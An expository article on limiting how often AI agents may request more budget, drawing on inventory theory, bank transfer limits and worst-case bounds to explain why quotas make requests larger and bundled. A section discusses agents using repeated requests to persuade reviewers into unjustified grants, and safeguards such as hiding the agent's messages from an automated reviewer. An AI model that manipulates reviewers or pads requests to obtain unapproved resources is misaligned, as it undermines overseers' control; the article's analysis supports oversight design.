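# Limits on how often an AI agent may ask for more budget, and the larger and bundled requests they can cause

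## Why an agent's budget requests are limited in number

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model picks a step, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Each step costs money because model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and cloud companies charge for machine time. People who deploy agents therefore often give each task a fixed budget of money, compute or time, and some let the agent ask for more when the budget runs short. A *request quota* is a limit on how many times the agent may ask, regardless of the amounts.

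A quota on budget requests saves work for whoever answers them and gives the agent fewer chances to persuade them to grant money it should not have. But an agent that may ask only twice has reason to ask for more each time than one that may ask at will, and to combine unrelated needs in one request. Whether a quota is worth having depends on how large these effects are and on how many tasks stop unfinished because nobody could foresee their cost.

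### The request channel

The agent starts with a budget. When it expects to run out, it sends a *budget request* for a specific amount, usually with a reason. A *reviewer*, who may be a person or another automated system, approves the amount, reduces it, or refuses the request. The amount approved is the *grant*. After a refusal, the agent has to finish with what it has left, deliver part of the task, or stop.

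One budget can cover several resources. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal contract that sets separate ceilings on tokens, calls to outside services, web searches, computing time and dollars. Reaching any one ceiling ends the run, so an agent can run out of computing time with most of its money unspent.

Suppose a company has a coding agent move its customer database from an old system to a new one, with a starting budget of $500 and 24 hours. Halfway through, the agent finds that the tables are much larger than documented, so copying and checking them will take about $200 more compute. Many of the postal addresses have no postcode, and a commercial address file that would fill the gaps costs $150. The final switch-over has to wait for a quiet period on the company's website, so the agent needs twelve more hours. A reviewer could decide these needs one by one, and could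 reasonably approve the compute and the hours but leave the postcodes for a clerk to fix later.

Better planning prevents some of these shortfalls. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight language models on 500 software-repair tasks, four times each. Two runs of the same task could differ in token use by as much as 30 times, though on average the most expensive run cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. The models' estimates of their own token use correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best and were systematically too low, so a starting budget based on the agent's own estimate will tend to fall short. In a later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), rerunning an identical task description produced a spread of only 1.34 times. A single trial run costing eleven cents predicted spending on a new task with a typical error of 36%,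 against 161% without any measurement. Neither study's findings would have helped much with the migration, where the shortfall comes from facts about the data that nobody knew when setting the budget.

### Why agents have a spending cap

Letting an agent spend whatever it needs would eliminate the requests, but a malfunctioning agent could then run up a large bill. The security firm Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Ye and Tan describe a slower case in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when a $47,000 invoice arrived.

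Most recorded overruns are much smaller. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "budget" and "runaway" and kept 110 entries from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, each supported by a quoted report. The rest are mostly gaps that maintainers acknowledged and requests for budget controls that did not exist. Two people labelled the entries independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The largest single loss was about $2,150. Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays each time, are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries.

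The catalogue shows the same failure in many projects written by different people. It cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported them. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found candidate cases in 12, though only one person classified the projects.

A cap with automatic top-ups gives little protection. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a token wallet that Branden Jenkins, CEO of the software company Maxio, had set up to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Jenkins noticed the waste over dinner, on a phone dashboard. Many of his staff have a stricter rule and must ask for approval when they hit a limit.

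Budget requests go to a reviewer because more money may not help. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at intermediate spending and then levelled off, and that in the most expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An agent that requests more budget may be short of funds or may be stuck, and its remaining budget looks the same either way, so somebody has to read the request to work out which it is.

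### What repeated requests do to a reviewer

Reading budget requests takes attention, and the best evidence on how well that attention holds up comes from a similar kind of request, the permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and it describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

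Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so an approval rate that high does not prove inattention. An experiment from the same announcement is stronger evidence of it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval, but neither point readily explains why the rate fell within a session.

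Other researchers report the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which had a very small sample, only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session.

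This may apply less to budget requests, since a single task might produce a handful of them rather than hundreds, and each one states an amount of money. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of its permission prompts. The gap is what one would expect if people read rarer requests more closely, but it is weak evidence that they do, because users may reject a plan merely because they would have done the job differently. Fatigue from budget requests is most likely where one reviewer serves many agents. If forty agents each ask five times a day, the reviewer receives 200 requests; a quota of two a day per agent reduces that to at most 80.

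### Every request is another chance to persuade

The other reason for a quota is that more tries give an agent more chances to get an unjustified request approved by mistake, even if the reviewer never tires. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves an unjustified request with probability *p*, and the agent may try *n* times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, that chance is 14% over three tries and 64% over twenty.

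Real tries are not independent. A reviewer who has refused once may read the next version with more suspicion, in which case the formula overstates the agent's chance of approval. But an agent can also learn from the refusal which argument failed and write a better one, and then the formula understates that chance. Either way, the agent gains something from each further try, and a quota removes that gain.

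Anthropic guards against persuasion in two ways when an automated reviewer decides on Claude Code's commands in place of the user. It removes the agent's own messages from the record the reviewer sees so that, as Anthropic explains, the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also counts refusals, and after three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a human takes over. Only the second measure transfers easily to budgets. A reviewer can tell what a command will do by reading it, but a budget request is largely a claim about future work, and a reviewer who ignored the agent's account of that work would have little left to judge. Logs of past spending help, but they do not show what the remaining work is for.

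### Limits on number, size and total

People who speak of "capping an agent's requests" may mean any of three rules, and each leaves open what the others close.

A request quota limits how many times an agent may ask for more budget. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies agents that ask their users questions, caps the number of messages regardless of how many items each one contains. Similarly, a plain quota doesn't limit the amount of each budget request, so with two requests the migration agent could ask for $50 twice or $5,000 twice.

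Limiting the size of each budget request doesn't limit how many an agent can make. Jenkins's wallet effectively had a size limit, since every refill was exactly $1,000, but the refills could continue indefinitely. A limit on the total caps the sum regardless of the number or size of the requests. After spending its annual AI budget in four months, Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*. That rule caps monthly spending without requiring anyone to review a request.

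Limits on the number and size of requests can interact in ways nobody intended. If the migration agent may make two requests of at most $150 each, it can obtain at most $300, but it needs $350. It therefore cannot have both the address file and the extra compute, even though no reviewer has judged either to be a waste of money.

### Why an honest agent inflates and bundles

*Inflation* means asking for more in one request than the agent would if it could freely ask again. Suppose the migration agent has one request left. It estimates that the extra compute will cost $200, but the cost could be as high as $280. If it could ask again later, it would request $200 now. With only one request, it does better to ask for $280, because any shortfall would leave the migration unfinished. This need not involve deception, since the agent can state that $200 is the estimate and $80 the margin, but the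 request is still larger than it would have been without the quota. The size of the increase depends on how many requests remain and how uncertain the cost is.

If the migration then takes only $200, the remaining $80 is *idle budget*, money that the reviewer granted and the agent never used. Idle budget doesn't hurt an agent whose only aim is to finish, but it hurts the company if that money had to be held back from other work.

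*Bundling* means putting needs that a reviewer could decide separately into one request. If an agent has one request left and needs compute, an address file and twelve more hours, it asks for all three together because it would have to give up anything it left out. A reviewer in a hurry may then approve the file just to grant the rest. Reviewers also add to the pressure to bundle. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) discuss a similar choice about agents' access rights. They argue that when every small extension needs approval, users are likely to approve broad increases so that the work can go on.

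Agents make larger and bundled requests simply to finish the task, so making them more honest does not remove these habits. The habits also make a dishonest agent harder to spot, because if every agent under the quota pads its requests, a padded request is little evidence that the agent sending it is dishonest.

### The choices a designer faces

Setting a quota on requests also indirectly sets their size, so the trade-off between number and size comes first. If requests grow, the designer has to decide how to handle the excess, for instance by capping each request or taking back idle budget. The next choice is the *counting rule*, which determines whether a message with several needs counts as one request or more. How strict that rule should be depends partly on how language-model agents actually behave under a cap, which may differ from what their incentives suggest.

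The designer can choose the limit by weighing reviewers' time against the tasks that would fail because the agent could not make one more request. The limit can be a fixed quota for the whole task, a *refilling allowance* that regains requests at a set rate up to a maximum, or a *per-phase limit* that gives each stage its own quota. A per-phase limit would prevent the migration agent from using up, during copying, the requests it will need at the switch-over. The designer may also decide to limit approvals or total spending instead of requests.

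## How fewer requests make each one larger

Shops and factories faced this trade-off long before AI agents existed. A shop that orders stock once a year pays to store a large delivery for months, while one that orders every week stores very little but pays for fifty-two deliveries. In 1913 the American engineer Ford Whitman Harris published a formula for the order size that minimizes the combined cost of storage and delivery. According to Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, it has become one of the most cited results in operations management.

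### The order-size formula

Harris's formula is

Q = √(2KD/h)

Q is the size of each order, K is the fixed cost of placing an order, D is the amount the shop uses per day, and h is the cost of keeping one unit in stock for a day. The formula minimizes the sum of two daily costs, ordering and storage. The shop places D/Q orders a day, which costs KD/Q. Its stock falls steadily from Q to zero between deliveries, so it holds Q/2 on average, which costs hQ/2. Larger orders reduce the ordering cost and raise the storage cost. The total is lowest where the two are equal, and solving KD/Q = hQ/2 for Q gives the formula.

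The cheapest size for a budget request can be calculated like the cheapest size for a stock order, by balancing the cost of each order against the cost of holding what was ordered. Suppose an agent runs for months and spends $100 a day. Each request takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time, and each unspent dollar the agent holds costs the company one cent a day, because another project could have used it. The cheapest request size is √(2 × 2 × 100 / 0.01) = $200, requested every two days. If each request cost $8 instead of $2, the cheapest size would be $400, requested every four days. Quadrupling the cost of a request only doubles its size, because the size is proportional to the square root of that cost.

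A quota has the same effect without charging anyone. If the reviewer's time still costs $2 but the company allows only one request every four days, the agent has to ask for $400 each time, as it would if a request cost $8. The quota has in effect added $6 to the cost of a request. Economists call this implied cost a shadow price, and here it is the value of the later request that the agent gives up by asking now. The shadow price rises quickly as the quota tightens. An agent allowed N requests a day must ask for D/N each time, and the K that would produce requests of that size is hD/(2N²), so halving N quadruples K.

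Factories have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Erlenkotter notes that cheaper ways of setting up machines and placing orders led to smaller lots and lower stocks.

A quota does less damage when each request already takes a lot of effort. *End-of-Life Inventory Management Problem* (2021) compares placing one order with placing several for a product near the end of its life. With no starting stock and a fixed cost of 5,000 per order, the limit of one order added little to the total cost. With a fixed cost of 1,000, the average loss was above 10% for every starting stock tested. A budget request that takes a reviewer two minutes is closer to the case with the lower fixed cost, where a strict quota changes behaviour most.

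### An example with an uncertain cost

Harris's shop knows how much it will use, whereas an agent often cannot know what the rest of its task will cost.

Suppose an agent has spent its starting budget and the rest of the task will cost $10 on average. The cost follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of it exceeding *t* dollars is e^(−*t*/10). Small costs are common and large ones are rare: half of such tasks need less than $7, and one in twenty needs more than $30. The agent wants a 95% chance of finishing. Its *cover*, the total it can obtain if it uses every request it has, must then be about $30, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. (The exact figure is 10 × ln 20 = 29.96.)

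An agent that may ask only once has to ask for the whole $30, three times the average cost. With more requests it can ask for less at a time and come back only when it needs to. To find the average amount the reviewer will grant, multiply each request by the chance that the agent has to make it, and add up:

expected grants = w₁ + w₂ × P(X > w₁) + w₃ × P(X > w₁ + w₂) + …

X is the cost of the task and w₁, w₂, w₃ are the successive requests. *Reservation and Checkpointing Strategies for Stochastic Jobs* (Gainaru, Goglin and colleagues, 2019) derives a version of this formula for people who reserve time on shared computers, with extra terms for the time spent saving and restarting work.

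If all *k* requests have the same size *w*, each grant has probability *q* = e^(−*w*/10) of running out before the task is done. The average number of requests is then 1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*k*−1) = (1 − *q*^*k*)/(1 − *q*), and the expected total granted is *w* times that number. With a limit of two requests, *w* is $14.98 and *q* is 0.224, so on average the agent makes 1.224 requests and receives $14.98 × 1.224 = $18.33.

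The agent spends $9.50 on average, however many requests it is allowed. It would spend $10 if it could always continue, but in 5% of cases it uses up its total budget before finishing, and those tasks would have needed another $10 on average. The expected idle budget is the expected total of the grants minus $9.50.

| Equal requests allowed | Size of each | Expected requests made | Expected grants | Expected idle budget |
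|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 1 | $30.0 | $20.5 |
| 2 | $15 | 1.2 | $18.3 | $8.8 |
| 3 | $10 | 1.5 | $15.0 | $5.5 |
| 6 | $5 | 2.4 | $12.1 | $2.6 |
| 30 | $1 | 10 | $10.0 | $0.5 |

All five agents are equally likely to finish, but the reviewer has to release different amounts of money to them. When an agent can make only one request, about two thirds of the grant goes unspent on average. Allowing a second request cuts the unspent budget by more than half, and the reviewer reads only 0.2 more requests per task, because most tasks cost less than $15. Raising the limit from six requests to thirty reduces the unspent budget by only another $2 and more than quadruples the number of requests the reviewer reads. Once requests are small, the expected unspent budget is about half of one request, because the task is about as likely to end early in the last grant as late in it.

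A tight quota leaves more money idle when the standard for finishing is stricter. For a 99% chance of finishing, the budget has to cover costs of up to $46. An agent with one request then leaves $36 idle on average, compared with $20.50 at the 95% standard. With six equal requests, the average rises only from $2.60 to $4.30.

### Why the last request is the largest

Equal requests are simple to calculate, but they are not the best way to divide the cover. Suppose an agent with two requests asks for *a* first and, if that runs out, for the remaining 30 − *a*. Its expected grants are

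*a* + (30 − *a*) × e^(−*a*/10)

Expected grants are lowest where e^(*a*/10) = 1 + (30 − *a*)/10, which gives *a* ≈ 10.7. The agent asks for $10.7 and then, if necessary, for $19.2. This lowers expected grants from $18.3 to $17.3. The agent always makes the first request but makes the second only 34% of the time, so a dollar of margin costs less on average in the second request than in the first.

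The same calculation works for longer sequences. If one request is for *w* dollars, the next should be for 10 × (e^(*w*/10) − 1), which is always larger than *w*. With three requests, the best sizes are about $6.4, $9.0 and $14.6, and expected grants are $14.3. With six, the requests grow from $2.9 to $8.7, and expected grants are $11.7. The gain over equal requests is modest, and the reviewer has slightly more to read because a smaller first grant runs out more often. For example, an agent allowed two requests makes 1.34 on average instead of 1.22.

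These figures also show the value of each additional request. Having a second request reduces expected grants by $12.7, from $30 to $17.3, and having a third reduces them by another $3.0. An agent with two requests left gives up far more by using one than an agent with ten left, which is why requests grow as the quota runs down.

Without a quota, the requests no longer grow. Gainaru and colleagues prove that the best reservations all cover the same amount of new work when a job's length is exponentially distributed, the user can save work at the end of every reservation, and the number of reservations is unlimited. If a task's cost is exponentially distributed with an average of $10, and the agent has spent $10 without finishing, the rest will still cost $10 on average. An agent with unlimited requests therefore faces the same problem each time and should ask for the same amount. Under a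 quota, the problem changes with each request because one fewer remains.

Harris's square-root relationship also roughly holds in this unlimited case. If reviewing each request costs 50 cents of time, a request of about $3 minimises the combined cost of grants and reviewing. If it costs $2, the best size is about $5.70, so quadrupling the reviewing cost nearly doubles the request size.

Whether requests should also grow on other tasks, and by how much, depends on how the costs are distributed. In general, the next request should equal the probability that the task finishes within the current request, divided by the probability density of the cost at the point where that request runs out. When larger costs are steadily less likely, as with the exponential distribution, each request should be larger than the one before. When every cost up to some maximum is equally likely, equal requests are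 best. If most costs cluster near a known high figure, the agent should ask for a large amount first and a small top-up later. Bai and colleagues found that a few software-repair tasks have far higher token costs than the rest (a heavy right tail), which favours growing requests.

### When unfinished work is lost

The example assumes that the agent keeps its progress when a grant runs out. Some jobs have to start again from the beginning, so the grants for failed attempts are lost. Aupy, Gainaru and colleagues (2018) study this case for reserved computing time in *Reservation Strategies for Stochastic Jobs*, again with no limit on the number of reservations. If the job's length is exponentially distributed, the first reservation should be about 0.74 times the average length, and their recurrence gives about 2.1 and 3.9 times the average for the next two. For a job that costs $10 on average,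 the agent would ask for $7.40, then $21, then $39, with each request meant to cover a complete run.

Aupy and colleagues prove that if every job length within a range is equally likely, the best plan is a single reservation for the maximum. A quota of one would then do no harm, because the user would not want a second reservation. An agent that can save its work has much more use for extra requests than one that has to start over.

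A brain-imaging job studied by Gainaru and colleagues runs for 21 hours on average but can take 80. A user who makes one reservation has to book all 80 hours. Booking 20 hours first, and 80 more only if the job doesn't finish, lowers the expected booking to 47.2 hours, even though the unfinished attempt is wasted. Saving the work after the first reservation and splitting the rest into two reservations lowers it to 41.5 hours, even though saving and restarting take seven hours each.

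Users of shared computers already behave roughly like this. Aupy and colleagues report that one laboratory at Vanderbilt University books as much time as its last few runs took on average and, after a failure, books 1.5 to 2 times as much. Some users of large research computers book enough time up front to cover 99% of jobs.

### Six transfers a month

For many years American banks worked under a quota of this kind, a federal limit of six transfers a month from a customer's savings account to their checking account. Until March 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, required banks to hold reserves against money in checking accounts, about 10% for larger balances, but not against savings. From 1994 banks avoided much of this requirement by moving customers' money, on their own books, into linked savings accounts that the customers never saw. Styczynski (2026), in *Retail Sweep Behavior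 Since the Elimination of Reserve Requirements*, estimates that by April 2012 more than 3,000 institutions had started such programmes, covering about $800 billion. When a customer's payments came due, the bank had to move money back, which used one of the six transfers.

Each transfer back to checking is like a budget request. Money left unused in checking is like idle budget, because the bank must hold reserves against it. Anderson and Nair (2005), in *A Specialized Inventory Problem in Banks*, calculated how much extra money the bank should leave in checking after each transfer. They proved that the best amount never falls as the bank uses up its transfers and never rises as the end of the month approaches.

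In one example, a customer with $6,500 in savings and nothing in checking withdraws $500. With 21 days left in the month, the best cushion is $1,000 if the bank has made one or two transfers, $1,500 after three, $4,500 after four, and $6,000, which is all the remaining savings, after five. With five days left, the bank needs no cushion until it has made four transfers, and even after five it needs only $1,000.

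Time has no such effect in the exponential example, where the remaining cost always averages $10. Most tasks are more like the bank's month, because less can go wrong near the end. An agent making its last request has good reason to ask for a wide margin if half the work remains, but much less reason if only the final checks remain.

Banks complied with the limit of six transfers a month by moving the entire savings balance on the sixth, because a seventh would have made the whole sum subject to reserves. According to the Chicago Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, the money then stayed in checking until the end of the monthly cycle. Anderson and Nair point out that for a customer with $10 million, this could add $1 million to the reserves the bank had to hold. According to *One Way Sweep Arrangement* (2000), a legal opinion from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then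 supervised savings banks, Federal Reserve staff had accepted arrangements that emptied the savings account on the sixth transfer, because the six-transfer limit still restricted how far savings could serve as checking money.

Small early transfers could lead to a much larger one later. Anderson and Nair compare two settings for the same account, one refilling checking to $3,000 and the other to $5,000. At $3,000 the bank needed all six transfers and had to move the whole balance, while at $5,000 it needed only five, so most of the money stayed in savings. An agent that asks for too little at first can likewise use up its quota and end with one very large request.

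The cushions come from a model, not from records of what banks did. But bank managers described to Anderson and Nair a cruder version of the same pattern, such as $1,000 for the first transfer and $2,000 for the second. Congress was then considering a bill to raise the limit from six transfers to 24, which Anderson and Nair concluded would reduce banks' idle reserves.

### The worst case

So far the agent has known how likely the task is to need each amount of budget. Suppose instead that it knows only that the task needs between 1 and U units, and that it must be able to finish in every case. However the agent sizes its *k* requests, for at least one amount in that range the reviewer grants about U^(1/*k*) times what the task needs, or more.

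The proof takes a few lines. Let t₁, t₂, …, t_k be the total granted after each request. The first total must be at least 1, since a smaller one could never be enough, and the last must be at least U. If the task costs exactly 1, the reviewer has granted t₁ times too much. If it costs slightly more than t₁, the agent needs a second request, and the total is then almost t₂/t₁ times the cost. The same holds at every later step. Now multiply these ratios:

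(t₁/1) × (t₂/t₁) × (t₃/t₂) × … × (t_k/t_(k−1)) = t_k ≥ U

If *k* ratios multiply to at least U, at least one of them must be U^(1/*k*) or larger, so at least one step over-grants by that factor or arbitrarily close to it. The agent can do no better than to make all the ratios equal, with totals of U^(1/*k*), U^(2/*k*) and so on up to U.

| Requests allowed | Over-granting factor when U = 64 | Best successive requests |
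|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 8, 56 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, 12, 48 |
| 6 | 2 | 2, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |

The last request is again the largest, by a wider margin than in the exponential example. With three requests, it makes up three quarters of the cover. By the same formula, the designer has to allow at least ln U / ln *r* requests, rounded up, to keep over-granting within a factor of *r*.

Bai and colleagues found a thirtyfold spread between runs of one software task. If a designer knew only that range, guaranteeing enough budget for any run could mean granting up to 30 times what the run needs with one request, 5.5 times with two, and 3.1 times with three. Repeated runs usually differ much less, so an agent should expect a far smaller excess on an ordinary task.

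With unlimited requests, the worst case no longer depends on U, even if each failed attempt is lost. This is the online bidding problem, in which a player makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold and then pays the sum of all the bids. If the player doubles the bid each time, the total is at most four times the threshold, because the last bid is less than twice the threshold and the total is less than twice the last bid. *Incremental Medians via Online Bidding* proves that no fixed sequence of bids can guarantee a lower ratio. Choosing the starting point at random lowers the expected ratio to *e*, about 2.72. Under a quota, the worst case has no such ceiling, because U^(1/*k*) grows with U.

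Most agents know more than this but less than the agent in the exponential example. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) studies a case in between, in which the bidder has a prediction that may be wrong. It evaluates a strategy by its cost when the prediction is right and when it is as misleading as possible. An agent under a quota has to balance the same two risks when it decides how far to trust its own estimate.

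### Assumptions behind the figures

The exponential example assumes that the agent knows the correct odds, which real agents often don't. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents can predict their own resource use, confirms that they underestimate it and adds that their first-turn estimates often differ from later ones. Human judgement is of limited help. In the tasks that Bai and colleagues examined, 6.7% of those that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

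Under a quota, an agent that underestimates its costs leaves more tasks unfinished. If it believes the average task costs $10 but the true average is $15, a $30 budget gives it an 86% chance of finishing instead of the 95% it expects. Without the quota, the agent would correct the same mistake with one more request.

The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the remaining cost as it works. In the database migration, the agent knows far more about the size of the tables once it has copied half of them. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that uses the run so far to update a forecast of an agent's remaining token use. If forecasts improve as the agent works, later requests can be closer to the true need, and the last one can be smaller. A tight quota is then more wasteful than the table suggests, because it makes the agent ask for a wide margin early, before it can tell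 whether it needs one.

The table's figures for idle budget also assume that the agent asks for no more than it needs at each step. Nothing in the example penalises idle budget, so an agent that cared only about finishing could ask for $30 at once in every row, or for far more. A penalty would give it a reason to ask for less. Suppose an agent with one request loses a dollar for every idle dollar. It will ask for $30 only if finishing is worth $190 to it. If finishing is worth $100, it will ask for $24 and accept a 91% chance of finishing.

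The reviewer in these examples grants every request in full. If the agent expected the reviewer to cut each request by a fifth, it would have to ask for $37.50 to receive $30.

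## Limiting the harm of oversized requests

A reviewer who sees agents ask for three times what they spend may approve only a fixed share of every request, but agents that expect the cut will ask for more to offset it. In the earlier example, where the rest of the task costs $10 on average, an agent with one request needs $30 for a 95% chance of finishing. If it expects to receive only half, it asks for $60, receives $30 and leaves as much unused as before. An agent that doesn't expect the cut asks for $30, receives $15 and leaves the task unfinished 22% of the time instead of 5%. The cut therefore hurts only the agents that ask for what they need, and the reviewer can no longer tell whether an agent that requests $60 needs $60 or $30.

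### Orders during a shortage

Manufacturers face the same problem when they can't make as much as retailers want. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, model a manufacturer whose output is uncertain and which fills the same fraction of every retailer's order in a shortage. Each retailer chooses the order that minimises its own expected cost, given what the others order. Lee and colleagues prove that retailers order more than they would if supply were unlimited. The manufacturer can therefore learn little about real demand from the orders, and may even draw the wrong conclusion from them.

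Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, show that a broad class of allocation rules has this weakness. Their companion paper, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (1999), adds that proportional cuts may leave no stable set of orders, meaning that whatever the retailers order, at least one would gain by changing its order. A retailer can then justify any order above its real need.

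Uniform allocation removes the incentive to inflate orders. It offers every retailer an equal share, fills smaller orders in full, and divides what is left among the others. In an example from ZLC, a logistics research centre in Zaragoza, two retailers order 80 and 40 units from a supply of 100. Proportional cuts give them 67 and 33, while uniform allocation gives them 60 and 40, and the first retailer would still get 60 if it ordered 800. A reviewer with one pool of money and many agents could use the same rule, but an equal split does not account for which agent would lose most from a shortfall. Cachon and Lariviere prove that no rule that makes retailers order honestly can also maximise their total profit.

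In the experiment reported in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, participants playing retailers for real money over-ordered substantially less than the standard theory predicted. Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found that when demand is uncertain, people also order less truthfully than the same theory predicts. The incentive to over-order predicts the direction of the effect better than its size, and neither experiment tested language models.

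Buyers can also hoard when they order only what they want. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain over 1,370 days. The chain's warehouse filled orders first come, first served, so a store that overstated its needs would only receive goods it didn't want. Yet when the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the chance that a store ordered it on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. The stores wanted the extra stock because they expected the warehouse to run out.

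Inflation under a request quota is mostly hoarding of this kind, so a rule that only discourages lying will not make requests smaller.

Better information can help when the expected shortage isn't real. Lee and colleagues recommend that manufacturers share their production and stock figures, so that retailers don't over-order because they wrongly expect a shortage. The equivalent for an agent is an accurate count of the requests it has left. In the same example, an agent with two requests left should ask for about $11 first, but if it wrongly believes it has only one, it will ask for $30.

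### A cap on the size of each request

A cap on request size directly limits how much an agent can inflate each request. But combined with a quota of *k* requests, a cap of *c* dollars per request also limits the total cost the agent can cover to *kc* dollars. The table gives the chance of finishing the same task, 1 − e^(−*kc*/10).

| Cap on each request | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 6 requests |
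|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 39% | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| $10 | 63% | 86% | 95% | 99.8% |
| $15 | 78% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the cap from $15 to $10 while keeping the quota at two raises the share of unfinished tasks from 5% to 14%. The tasks that fail are the expensive ones, and they fail only after the agent has spent everything it could get. Averaged over all tasks, spending on unfinished ones is $1.50 per task with $30 available ($30 × 5%) and $2.70 with $20 available. The lower cap therefore reduces idle budget but nearly doubles spending on unfinished tasks.

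To keep a 95% chance of finishing, the cap must be at least $30 divided by the number of requests. A cap at exactly that level forces all requests to be equal, which costs only slightly more than the best sequence. The cap therefore does little harm if the designer derives it from the budget the task needs, but a lot if the designer picks a round number that seems generous for one request. A company can also send requests above the cap to a more senior reviewer instead of refusing them, which lets expensive tasks continue but requires some extra reviewing.

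Lee and colleagues describe a looser limit that some computer and retail companies use. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and may change the new figure by up to 15% four weeks after that. The third figure is binding. If an agent under this rule forecast its average cost of $10, it could raise the figure to $14.95 at most, and 22% of its tasks would run out of money. To be able to raise the figure to $30, it would have to start at about $20, so it would inflate its forecast instead of its later request.

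### Approving once and paying in stages

A reviewer can approve $30 in a single decision and release it $10 at a time, as the agent uses it up. The agent then leaves $5.50 idle on average instead of $20.50. Three separate requests for $10 would leave the same amount idle, but the reviewer would have to read all three instead of one.

Staged payment also makes it cheap to plan for rare, expensive tasks. Raising the chance of finishing from 95% to 99% adds more than $15 to the average idle budget if the agent receives all the money at once, but only about 20 cents if it receives $10 at a time, because it rarely needs the later payments.

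The company doesn't have to set aside the full amount for every agent. Suppose it approves $30 for each of 100 such agents, or $3,000 in total. Together they will spend about $950 on average, and if their costs are independent, the total will almost never exceed $1,200. The calculation fails if a common cause, such as a price rise or a faulty tool, makes many tasks expensive at once.

Staged payment limits idle budget but not waste. The reviewer has authorised the full $30, so an agent stuck in a loop will collect the second and third payments as easily as the first. Checking the work before each further payment reduces the waste, because a failure in the first stage then costs $10 instead of $30. Most tasks need only one payment, so there is half a check per task on average. But if a person does the checking, each check uses some of the attention the quota was meant to save.

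The system in *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) automates the check. It divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. A subtask receives its token budget only after a controlling program has confirmed that the subtasks it depends on are complete. The program checks the business records, such as the state of a customer's order, and ignores the agent's statement that the work is done. Each subtask gets its ordinary budget only once, even if it is restarted or renamed. Unused tokens return to a common pool when the subtask ends.

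The program, not the agent, sets the amount of each request. It starts with the highest demands in earlier, successful runs and the measured length of the subtask's first call to the model, then adds a margin. If the result exceeds the subtask's cap or the money left, the program halts ordinary work and records why. It may not grant less without reporting it, so an agent never has to guess how much to pad a request.

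These limits did little harm to ordinary work. On customer-service tasks, one language model succeeded 76% of the time with or without the system, and another succeeded 86% of the time with it and 83% without it. When Chen and colleagues fed the agent enormous tool outputs to run up its bill, the system cut token use by up to 77%.

It also kept a reserve for subtasks that ran out of budget or got stuck. Both the amount and the number of attempts were fixed for the whole task. Under the three kinds of attack tested, 55% to 64% of tasks succeeded with the reserve, compared with 21% to 31% without it. The attacks make overruns far more common than normal, but the difference is still a reason to avoid one-time budgets that can't be increased. The reserve only helps with subtasks that somebody listed in advance. The agent can't add new ones, so in the database migration it would have had no budget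 for the missing postcodes.

### Taking back unused budget

Google dealt with oversized requests for computing power long before AI agents. Its Borg system assigns jobs to machines, and each job has a limit on the processor time and memory it may use. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues report in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) that users often set these limits too high, because Borg normally kills a task that exceeds its memory limit and may slow down one that exceeds its processor limit.

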